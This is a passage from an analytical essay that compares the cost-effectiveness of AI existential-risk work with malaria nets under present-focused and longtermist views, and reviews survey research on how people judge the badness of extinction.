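The ranking also depends on how averse a donor is to making no difference or doing harm. Even slight aversion makes all the projects with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing. Projects with a 90% chance of helping, if they have any effect, can withstand small to moderate aversion, but even a low level brings the cost-effectiveness of most of the plausible ones within a factor of ten of that of malaria nets.

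A concern for present lives can also include animals. Rethink Priorities estimates that campaigns against cages for hens achieve the equivalent of 1,132 healthy human years per $1,000, based on its own estimates of how much animals can suffer. That is more than AI safety work achieves in any scenario it considers plausible. With much lower estimates for hens, the figure falls to 73. Someone who leaves out future people may therefore prefer funding hen campaigns to funding either AI safety or malaria nets.

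### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify

Governments normally apply a much easier test than GiveWell does. They ask whether a policy's benefits to their own citizens exceed its costs, and they put a high value on those citizens' lives.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this test to catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. Since at least five-ninths of the world's population would die, and a few per cent of Americans will die of other causes first, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe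 over the next decade. AI accounts for a little over half of this risk. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that most of the danger may come after the next decade.

US agencies value preventing an American death at around $10 million. By that standard, a $1 billion programme is worth funding if it saves 100 of roughly 340 million Americans in expectation. To do that, it needs to lower the risk of universal death by only 0.00003 percentage points. A donor who could fund malaria nets instead would need a reduction about 90 times as large. The 2018 estimate of 0.0001 points per $1 billion is well above the government's threshold but below the donor's. A government that valued foreign lives as highly as American ones would also have to compare the programme with global health work, because $10 million spent on GiveWell's programmes saves about 2,200 people.

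Cost-benefit analysis also has a political advantage. Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument "overshoots", because governments that followed it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for minuscule reductions in existential risk. Voters wouldn't accept this, but they would have good reason to accept a policy that protects their own lives at a reasonable price. Shulman and Thornley argue that such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one.

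They leave longtermism a smaller role. Some projects, such as refuges that would help civilisation recover after a catastrophe, could matter enormously later but do little for people alive now. A refuge for 1,000 people would save so few present lives that it would usually fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Longtermists can try to persuade citizens that such projects are worth paying for, and governments should fund them to the extent that citizens agree.

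### How much of its income a country should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of national income should go to reducing that risk if future generations count for nothing. He compares it with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP. A 1% risk of death from AI would be about three times as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing that risk would be worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of income.

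This is what people should be willing to pay if the money eliminated the whole risk. Jones's model allows for money that works less well. If δ₀ is the risk without any spending and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, the risk after total spending *X* is

δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−*aX*),

where *a* measures how effective the spending is. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. When he varies the assumptions at random, the average is 8.1%, though in a third of cases the best amount is zero. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline answer to 29.5%.

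The 15.8% doesn't fit the paper's own inputs, at least in the March 2025 version. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, so each expected American life saved costs about $40 million, four times what Jones says it is worth. The model appears to weigh the value of a life against only one year of spending, though people would have to pay for ten. With all ten years counted, even the first dollars spent would save American lives at about $25 million each, and the best amount to spend in the baseline would be zero.

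This doesn't affect Jones's simpler point that removing a 1% risk of death is worth a great deal of money, but it undermines the claim that his baseline assumptions justify spending a large share of GDP. His assumption about effectiveness is also strange for small budgets. In his formula, the first dollar does only twice as much good as the last dollar of a year's GDP, even though the first $1 billion could go to the most promising projects.

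### The guess about what a dollar achieves

The next table converts the estimates to the same unit so they are easier to compare. It treats each one as a fall in the chance that everyone now alive dies, and divides the cost by the current population of 8.2 billion. Jones's figure assumes that American spending protects the whole world.

| Source of the assumption | Percentage points of risk removed per $1 billion | Cost per expected life now |
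|---|---|---|
| Jones, first dollars spent | 0.000012 | $1 million |
| The 2018 estimate | 0.0001 | $122,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 0.001 | $12,200 |
| Rethink Priorities, excluding implausible scenarios | 0.002 to 0.072 | $170 to $6,100 |
| The 2022 comparison | 0.033 | $370 |

The highest cost is about 6,000 times the lowest. Some rows cover other extinction risks as well as AI, but that explains little of the difference. None of the figures comes from an experiment, and people who agree on whose lives count could still choose different estimates.

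Even an accurate estimate of what past spending achieved could overstate what a new donor's money would achieve, because the best opportunities get funded first. If each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk, the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, so it falls to a tenth when the total grows from $1 billion to $10 billion. Some people who favour work on existential risk expect its total funding to reach tens of billions over the coming decades, with returns 10 to 100 times lower than on the first billion. The $375 in the 2022 comparison would rise to $3,750 if returns were 10 times lower and to $37,500 if they were 100 times lower. Global health work would save lives more cheaply than safety work once returns on safety work fell below a twelfth of their level in that comparison.

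Health spending has diminishing returns too. In an example from GiveWell (2021), the first $1 million of nets goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves a life for every $5,000, while the next $2 million saves one for every $8,000. A large increase in funding is now having a similar effect. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it had halved the standard its health grants must meet and would now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life. GiveWell has also lowered its threshold this year. As more money goes into health, AI safety work has an easier standard to beat, although it may be receiving more money itself.

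Safety spending could also increase the danger, as in Binder's example of a technique that prompts an early launch. If a project has a 55% chance of lowering the risk and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected effect is a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. A cost of $375 per life then becomes $3,750. Malaria nets can also have unwanted effects, but they are very unlikely to kill more people than they save.

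All these figures measure the effect of donations. A talented researcher who would be hard to replace might save more lives by working on AI safety than by earning money to donate to either cause, even if an ordinary donation does more good in global health.

### Counting years of life

Malaria nets mostly save young children, while extinction would kill people of every age. If those children would each live another 60 years and the average person another 40, preventing a death with nets saves one and a half times as many years of life as preventing an average death from extinction. To match nets in years of life saved, $1 billion of safety work would then have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.0041 percentage points, up from 0.0027 when counting lives.

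The timing of the catastrophe can matter more. If only people alive today count, a later extinction means fewer lost years of life, because some of those people will already have died and the rest will be older. For simplicity, suppose their remaining lifespans are spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, for an average of 40. The table shows how much life they would lose under this assumption, depending on when extinction happened.

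| When everyone dies | Share of people now alive who are still living | Years of life lost, compared with extinction today |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100% | 100% |
| In 20 years | 75% | 56% |
| In 40 years | 50% | 25% |
| In 60 years | 25% | 6% |

Money spent now to prevent a catastrophe in 40 years therefore saves only a quarter as many years of life as the basic calculation assumes. Someone could avoid this reduction by counting everyone alive when the catastrophe happens, since it seems odd to say that a bomb set to explode in a thousand years harms nobody. But that would mean giving weight to people not yet born.

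Two possibilities strengthen the case for safety spending. First, if successful AI lets people live for 1,400 years, saving a 40-year-old would preserve almost as many years of life as saving a child. Second, work that prevents extinction may also prevent smaller disasters. For example, a method that stops an AI system from designing a pandemic could save a hundred million people even when humanity was not at risk of extinction.

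The prospect of advanced AI can also be a reason to spend more on health now. Coefficient Giving and the foundation it works with generally expect that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for health charity. Children who would die of malaria in 2027 can't wait for that wealth, so a donor who expects it has a reason to give sooner. This is a secondary reason for the $1 billion, and the main one is that Coefficient Giving expects much more charitable money to be available in future.

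### The difference in evidence

GiveWell calls the evidence for malaria nets "exceptionally strong". Many high-quality studies have found consistent effects, and researchers can return to a village to check whether families are still using their nets. For the Congo grant, GiveWell also used a survey to compare nearby households on opposite sides of provincial borders, where only one side had recently received nets, and found fewer child deaths on the side with newer nets. An independent researcher has tried to replicate the analysis, and GiveWell is reviewing the results.

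Much of the calculation is still uncertain. GiveWell attributes 56% of deaths among young children in the Congo at least partly to malaria, while a study of tissue samples in Sierra Leone, a similar setting, found about 43%. GiveWell also expects that half of the 92 million nets would have reached people without its grant. It describes its cost-effectiveness figures as "extremely rough" and advises against taking them literally. GiveWell (2017) reports finding errors that had thrown off another organisation's published estimate for a health programme by a factor of about 100.

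Experts can misjudge a treatment they can test by a factor of a hundred, so an equally large error about AI safety would not be surprising. Researchers can measure whether a technique makes today's systems behave better, but they can't observe whether it prevents extinction. Safety estimates also tend to come from people who already think the work is important. A donor who picks the cause with the most favorable estimate will often be relying on an estimate that is too optimistic.

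She should allow for this by lowering the estimate rather than ignoring it. Suppose she thinks the 2022 comparison has a one-in-ten chance of being right and that safety work otherwise achieves nothing. The cost per expected life is then $3,750, slightly less than in global health. If the chance is below one in twelve, health work is the better choice. A donor who also wants to be confident of helping somebody has a further reason to choose the nets, because a large enough donation will almost certainly save people.

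### When the ranking changes

The following table gives the cost per expected life saved among people alive today, before adjusting for age or timing. Safety work is cheaper than global health work wherever this cost is below $4,500.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | $1 billion removes 0.01% of the risk | $1 billion removes 0.1% | $1 billion removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.2 million | $122,000 | $12,200 |
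| 1% | $122,000 | $12,200 | **$1,220** |
| 5% | $24,400 | **$2,440** | **$244** |
| 20% | $6,100 | **$610** | **$61** |

Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% can therefore still prefer malaria nets if she thinks $1 billion of safety work would remove only a ten-thousandth of that risk, while someone who puts it at 1% can prefer safety work if she thinks the same money would remove a hundredth of it.

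When the two costs are close, which is cheaper can depend on when the catastrophe would happen. If the risk is 5% and safety work removes 0.1% of it, safety work costs about $61 per year of life saved for an immediate catastrophe, compared with $75 for global health work. For a catastrophe 20 years away, the cost of safety work rises to $108 and health work becomes cheaper, though the two are almost equal if the next health grant costs $100 per year of life. If the risk is 1% and safety work removes 1% of it, safety work costs only $54 even for a catastrophe 20 years away, but it is no longer cheaper than health work if a new safety donation achieves half as much as the average one.

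## Whether the two views favour the same AI safety work

If AI may kill everyone within a few decades, people who care about the living and people who care about the next billion years both have reason to prevent it. According to the convergence claim, they should therefore support nearly the same work, so the philosophical dispute changes little in practice. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander says he thinks longtermists do reach different conclusions from thoughtful people with shorter horizons, but "pretty rarely, in ways that rarely affect real practice".

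Simple arithmetic supports him. If several projects lower the probability of extinction and do nothing else, counting 10^16 future lives makes each project over a million times as valuable, but it doesn't change their ranking, because every project's value is multiplied by the same number. A donor choosing between two projects that lower the risk of the same catastrophe only needs to know which one lowers it more per dollar.

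It is normally suspicious when the same approach turns out to be best for two very different goals. This is less suspicious here because a single event would defeat both goals.

### When the agreement breaks down

The agreement between the two views depends on the danger coming soon. Suppose one project reduces the risk of extinction in ten years by two percentage points, and another reduces the risk of extinction in 40 years by three points. If the remaining lifespans of people alive today are spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, a catastrophe in ten years would take 77% as many years of life from them as one today, and a catastrophe in 40 years would take 25% as many. The first project is therefore worth about twice as much as the second to people alive today, but the second is worth 50% more for the long-term future.

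The risk also has to be high enough, and cheap enough to reduce, or someone who counts only the living will prefer to fund malaria nets. In Alexander's example, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or prevent a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who ignores future generations, while a longtermist would much rather prevent the war. Alexander doubts that such choices come up, because nobody can end a billion people's poverty with certainty, but a donor can face the same choice on a smaller scale and without certainty.

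*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, a forum post, gives ten admittedly weak arguments that agreement between the two views would be unsurprising. In one, a person makes the best plan she can for the next trillion years, then another for only the first hundred billion. The two plans will probably be identical, and this raises the question of how much more of the future she could ignore before they differed. Another argument is that detailed planning rarely extends beyond 10 to 25 years, which is well within most people's remaining lives, so both sides should try to leave the world in a strong position at the end of that period. A commenter objects that longtermists would want to build different strengths than other people would. This seems right, because plans for 80 years and for 1,000 years could both include alignment research, but a refuge or a treaty on settling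 space is much more useful in the second.

MacAskill, commenting on Alexander's post, called the agreement "a very fragile state of affairs". He worried that people who heard only about the risk of death would overlook the danger of AI permanently imposing bad values. He also worried that they might decide AI's benefits to themselves outweighed a small risk, and start campaigning for faster progress. Barnett now argues this way. He defends accelerating AI mainly because of its benefits to people alive today, and he thinks AI is very unlikely to directly cause extinction.

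The table gives a rough priority for each kind of work, assuming a substantial chance that AI will kill everyone within 20 years.

| Kind of work | People alive today | Humanity's continuation | Long future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and testing | High | High | High |
| A long pause that makes AI safer | Low, or harmful | High | High |
| Defence against disasters that kill millions | High | Low to medium | Low to medium |
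| Refuges and recovery plans | Low | High | High |
| Preventing a permanent dictatorship | Medium | Medium | High |
| Welfare of digital minds | Low | Low | Possibly very high |
| Making a surviving future better | Low | Low to medium | Possibly very high |

### Alignment research and testing

Shulman and Thornley include alignment research and research on how neural networks work internally in a package of measures against AI, nuclear and biological catastrophes. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, with perhaps $10 billion of that for AI. If it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, they value the American lives saved at $646 billion or more. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if people born later don't count.

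A longtermist government would spend more, but Shulman and Thornley expect the extra money to reduce the risk much less than the initial spending, partly because safety measures overlap. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the first chance, and a system for detecting new pathogens in waste water would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but the second one adopted removes only a quarter of a point.

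If 10^16 lives are at stake, that quarter of a percentage point would still be worth 25 trillion lives, so longtermism itself gives no reason to stop after the first measure. The argument still shows that both sides would start with much the same measures, and this agreement matters most while governments are spending little.

The two views may favour different research within alignment. Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or switch them off. Corrigibility would address most of the concerns of someone who fears being killed by a rogue system. But a perfectly obedient system would also obey a dictator. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests making advanced AI "not merely corrigible but also loaded with good, reflective values". A longtermist has more reason to work on giving AI such values, since they could influence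 civilisation for a very long time.

### Smaller disasters and refuges

Suppose a refuge has a 5% chance of saving 10,000 people from a catastrophe that kills everyone else, so it saves 500 lives in expectation. Suppose another project, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, removes a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone uses AI to design a pathogen that kills ten million people. This project saves 10,000 lives in expectation, 20 times as many as the refuge.

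The refuge's value for the long future depends on whether its occupants could rebuild civilisation. If they have a one-in-ten chance of doing so, the refuge raises humanity's chance of survival by half a percentage point, which is worth 50 trillion lives out of 10^16. The pathogen would kill about one person in 820, and the population could probably recover. The table shows each project's value in lives. Its second row uses the earlier example of someone who values humanity's continuation as much as 8.2 billion lives.

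| What counts | Refuge | Defence against the pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 500 | 10,000 |
| Humanity's continuation | 41 million | Almost nothing |
| 10^16 future lives, if populations recover | 50 trillion | Almost nothing |
| 10^16 future lives, if populations never regrow | 610 million | 12 billion |

In the last row, the survivors' descendants last as long as humanity otherwise would have but never become more numerous, a possibility Alexandrie and Eden raised about recovery from disasters. The pathogen defence then regains its 20-to-1 advantage, so a longtermist should prefer the refuge only if she expects a few thousand survivors to multiply.

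The pathogen defence is also worth more to a longtermist if ten million deaths could lead to a permanent collapse, perhaps by starting a war. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of this would add 10,000 expected future lives, as many as the project saves now. Let *q* be the chance that the refuge's occupants rebuild, and *c* the chance that the pathogen causes a permanent collapse. If populations can recover, the refuge is better for the long future when

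0.05*q* > 0.001*c*,

or when *c* is less than 50 times *q*. At the 10% chance of rebuilding assumed here, the refuge is better even if collapse is certain.

Refuges and recovery plans are more useful against pandemics and nuclear war than against a rogue AI, because a superintelligence trying to kill everyone could presumably find a bunker. Some refuges would also protect many people alive today. If an island country of five million could seal itself off from a pandemic, a 5% chance of saving everyone there would save 250,000 present lives in expectation.

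The priorities also differ for nuclear risk. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century but only a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from one. Preventing nuclear war therefore does more to save present lives than to protect the long future. They add, however, that a war could make humanity more vulnerable to a later existential catastrophe and could change the character of the societies that shape the future. Both qualifications would also apply to AI disasters that leave survivors.

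### Why a pause divides the views most sharply

Most safety work costs only money, but a pause in AI development can also cause deaths by delaying cures. Suppose a ten-year pause lowers the risk of extinction from 5% to 3%, which saves 164 million present lives in expectation. About 620 million people will die of other causes in that time. If AI would have prevented more than about 26% of those deaths, the pause causes more deaths than it prevents. For someone who values humanity's continuation as much as another 8.2 billion lives, the benefit doubles and the threshold rises to 53%. For a longtermist who expects a billion-year future, the pause gains 2% of that future's value and loses a hundred-millionth of it through the delay.

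The two views therefore conflict over this pause only if AI would soon save a great many lives. Someone who cares only about people alive today can support the pause if they expect AI to do little for health in its first decade. A longtermist might oppose the pause if it could become permanent or give a reckless developer the lead.

Barnett disputes that a pause would make AI much safer. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the problems and fixed them. If AI develops in the same way, a pause would mostly interrupt this learning, and neither view would support one. The comparison works much better for faults that kill a few people than for one that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to fix the next version. A commenter, titotal, also points out that people find it harder to adapt to a technology through use when it changes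 very quickly, which is a reason against accelerating AI.

Another commenter, Guy Raveh, suggests speeding up specialised scientific AI, such as the protein-structure system AlphaFold, while slowing down large language models. This would remove much of the conflict if specialised systems could provide most of the medical benefits. Barnett doubts that they could, because new treatments need factories and distribution as well as discoveries. He expects far more from general-purpose agents that can do many human jobs, but thinks the same abilities that would make them so useful also make them dangerous.

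Longtermists may have a further reason to slow AI development even if nobody is likely to die. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) lists slowing the "intelligence explosion", a very rapid increase in AI abilities, among the ways to keep humanity's options open. More time could help people avoid permanent choices they would later regret. Someone who counts only people alive today would have to weigh that benefit against a longer wait for medical treatments.

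Shulman and Thornley think a strong longtermist government might slow even technologies that pose very small risks, for example by paying researchers large salaries to do other things. Citizens could then pay higher taxes and miss out on cures.

### Permanent power

Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* gives several reasons why superintelligence could concentrate power. Human labour would soon become worthless, whoever could spend the most on computing would have access to the greatest intelligence, and an entire army could be loyal to one person.

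People alive today have good reason to fear this, especially if the regime would keep them alive for centuries. But many of them would consider it less bad than death. Suppose one project removes a 1% chance of extinction and another removes a 2% chance of a permanent dictatorship. If the dictatorship would make the lives of people alive today a fifth worse, the second project is worth as much to them as removing a 0.4% chance of extinction. If it would also destroy 90% of the future's value, the second project is worth as much to a longtermist as removing a 1.8% chance of extinction. So someone who counts only the living should fund the first project, and a longtermist should fund the second.

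### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that longtermists pay too much attention to preventing catastrophe and too little to the quality of the future if they succeed. He calls these two aims Surviving and Flourishing. The overall expected value is *S* × *F*, where *S* is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century and *F* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, as a share of the best that is feasible. Guaranteeing survival would add (1 − *S*)*F*, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add *S*(1 − *F*).

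MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival (*S*) and a future only 10% as good as it could be (*F*), which he says is close to his own view. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2% of the best feasible value, while perfecting the future would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as guaranteeing survival. With *S* at 99% and *F* at 1%, perfecting the future would be worth 9,801 times as much as guaranteeing survival.

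The result depends heavily on the low value of *F*. MacAskill thinks a world most people would call a utopia might still fall far short of the best feasible future. Suppose someone instead thinks that utopia achieves 90% of what matters and expects it to follow survival. With the same 80% chance of survival, guaranteeing survival then adds 18 percentage points, while perfecting the future adds only 8. People alive today could be very happy in a future that MacAskill scores at 10%, so a person who counts only them has little reason to work on the other 90%. MacAskill acknowledges that special obligations to present people generally favour work on survival.

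He also favours Flourishing because a world that nearly goes extinct is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable, so the future that safety work saves may be worse than average. But he concedes that Flourishing is probably harder to influence, and he claims only that it deserves priority comparable to Surviving's.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) surveys possible actions but warns that nobody has vetted them deeply. Its priorities include rules for settling space, the values that AI systems should have, and better AI tools for reasoning and coordination. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that nobody knows what the world will look like after superintelligence arrives, so a space treaty signed now might block a better one that people could write with its help. This objection is a serious problem for any measure meant to last. MacAskill's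 series includes a section on explicitly temporary commitments. A treaty with an expiry date would be less exposed to the objection, but it would also do less to protect the distant future unless later governments renewed it.

### The welfare of digital minds

AI systems may one day have experiences that matter morally, and Forethought's priorities include a regime of AI rights. On the total view, AI welfare could matter more than anything else, since computers might eventually run far more minds than there will ever be people. Someone concerned only with humans now alive would care about AI welfare only where mistreating AI systems put people in danger. Someone who counts every conscious being that exists today has reason to find out whether current systems are conscious, but not to plan for minds that might exist in 2200.

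Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry could think it more important to prevent digital suffering than to prevent a painless extinction. Rights for AI systems might also conflict with safety work. For example, a rule against deleting or altering conscious systems could make it harder to correct a dangerous one.

### Giving each view a share

Many people find both views partly convincing. They could choose between options by multiplying the value each view gives an option by their confidence in that view. In the refuge example, even 1% confidence in the total view makes the refuge worth 500 billion lives, so the 10,000 lives that the pathogen defence saves hardly affect the decision.

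*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* starts from a different intuition, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant call Proportionality. Under it, someone with 60% confidence in one moral view and 40% in another should spend 60% of her resources as the first recommends and 40% as the second does. With $10 million, she might give $6 million to defence against pathogens and $4 million to refuges. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) takes a similar approach, though its stated rationale is somewhat imprecise.

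Splitting money between the causes that each view favours can waste it. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor, Jane, who is torn between total utilitarianism and the view that creating people is wrong. If she divides her savings equally between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, their effects cancel out, although on both views malaria nets would have been better than nothing. A donor who funded one campaign to pause AI and another to accelerate it could make the same mistake. Alignment research would probably be a better use of the money on either view.

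Their solution is to imagine a representative for each view and ask what the representatives would agree to. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes a version in which each representative receives resources in proportion to the person's confidence in the view. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the idea precise with a version of the Nash solution. The basic Nash solution picks the deal that gives the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. They find that the bargaining approach has many of the advantages people hoped for, but so does a version of the multiplication method that first puts the theories' values on a common scale. They leave open which is better.

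The role Shulman and Thornley leave for longtermism in government works similarly. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

A pause is much harder to split between the two views than a budget. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooding mine with giraffes trapped in one shaft and canaries in another, where partially blocking both shafts kills all the animals. A compromise on AI could fail similarly if a pause were long enough to delay treatments but too short to finish the safety work. The representatives might do better to agree on a pause that lasts until developers pass specified safety tests, with extra money for medical research in the meantime.

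## How ordinary people judge extinction and near-extinction

Philosophers had argued about the badness of extinction for decades, but in 2019 Schubert and colleagues knew of no earlier research on how ordinary people judge it morally. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. On scales from 1 to 7, participants felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent extinction (an average of 6.0) and leaned towards funding that work ahead of education, health care and other areas of government (5.4). The better they expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be, with a correlation of 0.51.

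Someone who cares only about deaths could give all these answers except perhaps the last. Schubert and colleagues turned Parfit's comparison into an experiment to test whether people think extinction is uniquely bad. They report 2,507 participants in total from the British public, the American public and British students.

### Three outcomes and two steps

The main experiment randomly divided 1,251 British participants into five groups. The control group ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, the immediate death of 80% of people, and the immediate death of everyone. In that group, 83% put no catastrophe first and extinction last. Those participants then judged which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% dead and everyone dead. Only 23% (50 of 213) chose the second.

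The other four groups answered the same questions about altered versions of the outcomes. Schubert and colleagues later repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. They also repeated the control and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
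|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors reach a utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages exclude participants who gave an unexpected ranking. With those participants included, the British figures are 19% for the control version, 38% to 40% for the zebra, sterilisation and reminder versions, and 67% for the utopian version. The reminder version no longer has a small lead over the zebra and sterilisation versions, but the overall pattern is the same.

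### What each version tests

Schubert and colleagues included a zebra version because they expected participants to think less about each dying zebra than about each dying person. They chose zebras because losing the species would have little effect on humans. The result fits their explanation, but people are also used to hearing about endangered animals as species to conserve, so they may value the last few zebras mainly because they can breed. If so, many people already value the continuation of a species for its own sake, as Frick does with humanity, but forget about it when the victims are human.

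In the sterilisation version, 80% or 100% of people lose the ability to have children but nobody dies, which separates the loss of later generations from the killing. More than half of the British participants still thought the step from 0% to 80% was worse than the step from 80% to 100%. They may have been counting the people who could no longer have children, since the first step affects four times as many.

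The sterilisation effect was weaker in the United States, where it fell just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Schubert and colleagues used a slightly cautious form of the test, and the ordinary form would give about 0.043, so whether the result meets the threshold shouldn't matter much. With both countries combined, 39% found extinction uniquely bad in the sterilisation version and 22% in the control version. The effect is probably real, but it may be smaller among Americans.

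The reminder version kept the original three outcomes but asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could still have a long future if some people survived but would have none if everybody died. The share who found extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled in both countries, which Schubert and colleagues take as evidence that people otherwise neglect the long term. That is the most natural reading, though participants may also have taken the bold-type reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

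The reminder also included the possibility that the survivors would recover, which the control version did not mention. Parfit's ranking depends on that recovery. A participant in the control group who assumed civilisation would never recover from losing 80% of its people could care a great deal about the future and still think the first catastrophe did most of the damage.

In the utopian version, humanity lives for a very long time without war, crime or depression. If 80% of people die, the population eventually recovers to its original size and reaches the same future. If everyone dies, all human knowledge and culture is lost forever. Schubert and colleagues attribute the rise from 50% to 77% in Britain to the quality of this future. Their first group of Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present, so a much better one could plausibly change people's answers. But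 the utopian version also guarantees a full recovery and mentions the loss of culture, so quality may not explain the whole rise.

Even when extinction would prevent a utopia, about a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans thought the step to near-extinction was worse than the step from there to extinction. They needn't have misunderstood the question, since a strict person-affecting view supports their answer. On that view, missing the utopia doesn't harm people who are never born, and the first step kills four times as many people as the second.

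### Reflection and prior commitment

In both the United States and Britain, participants who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people might agree with Parfit more often if they thought more carefully, but the evidence for this is thin. The paper gives odds ratios of 1.2 for the American sample and 1.6 for the British one, and the 1.6 looks like a misprint for 1.16, the value implied by the reported coefficient. People who do well on such puzzles may also differ from others in education or in how comfortable they are with numbers.

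The Oxford students were somewhat more likely than the general public to find extinction uniquely bad without prompting. However, a third of the students in the control group gave an unexpected ranking, compared with about 15% in the utopian group, so the students who were asked the main question were selected differently in the two groups. The difference is still large when every student is counted, with 24% of the control group and 65% of the utopian group finding extinction uniquely bad.

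The people devoted to reducing existential risk came from the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, and all of them named it as their most important cause. In the control version, 24 out of 28 found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues think this judgement may be a key reason why people take up the work. The judgement could also result from taking up the work, because anyone who joins such a group will soon meet Parfit's argument. The contrast shows that the people who argue most about existential risk are unrepresentative on this question, so a campaigner who finds the loss of the future obviously worse than billions of deaths can expect most of the public to start from the opposite view.

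No independent team appears to have repeated the three-outcome experiment. Schubert and colleagues' own replications make it unlikely that the main result is a fluke, but they all use nearly the same wording and the same choice between two differences. That choice also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. A participant who thought the step to near-extinction was slightly worse would give the same answer as one who thought it four times as bad.

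### How likely and how important people think extinction is

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) later asked why societies do so little to prevent extinction if most people think it would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports five studies conducted between July 2022 and March 2024, four in the United States and one in China.

In three of the studies, 66% to 70% of participants said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, 21% to 27% thought it neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% thought it good. The 78% in the 2019 survey was probably higher because the only options were "bad" and "not bad".

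Participants in the first American study also rated reasons for their judgement. They gave most support to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people who would die. The loss of progress is close to Knutzen's argument from unfinished work. A duty to future generations could support either a concern for descendants or the full long-future case. The pain belongs to the present-person case. Most participants imagined a catastrophe with great suffering. They thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad.

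The next table compares the first American study (185 participants) with the Chinese study (143 participants). The "required" likelihood is how probable extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become the highest priority of governments and society.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Say extinction within 100 years would be bad | 69% | 70% |
| Median estimate of its likelihood this century | 5% | 15% |
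| Median required likelihood | 30% | 40% |
| Require a higher likelihood than they estimate | 71% | 64% |

The difference between the two countries' estimates is not statistically significant. About three-quarters of participants in each country put the likelihood at 1% or more. These estimates are probably sensitive to wording. Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within a century, but a person who doubts that humanity will end soon may still type 5% when asked for a percentage.

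In the first American study, 92% agreed that humanity could do something to reduce the danger at least slightly. A later group rated governments as having the most power to do so, with an average of 5.8 out of 7, followed by companies at 4.9. Ordinary citizens came last at 3.0.

### Sixth out of eight

When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues by importance, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average. It ranked below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above transport and car crashes.

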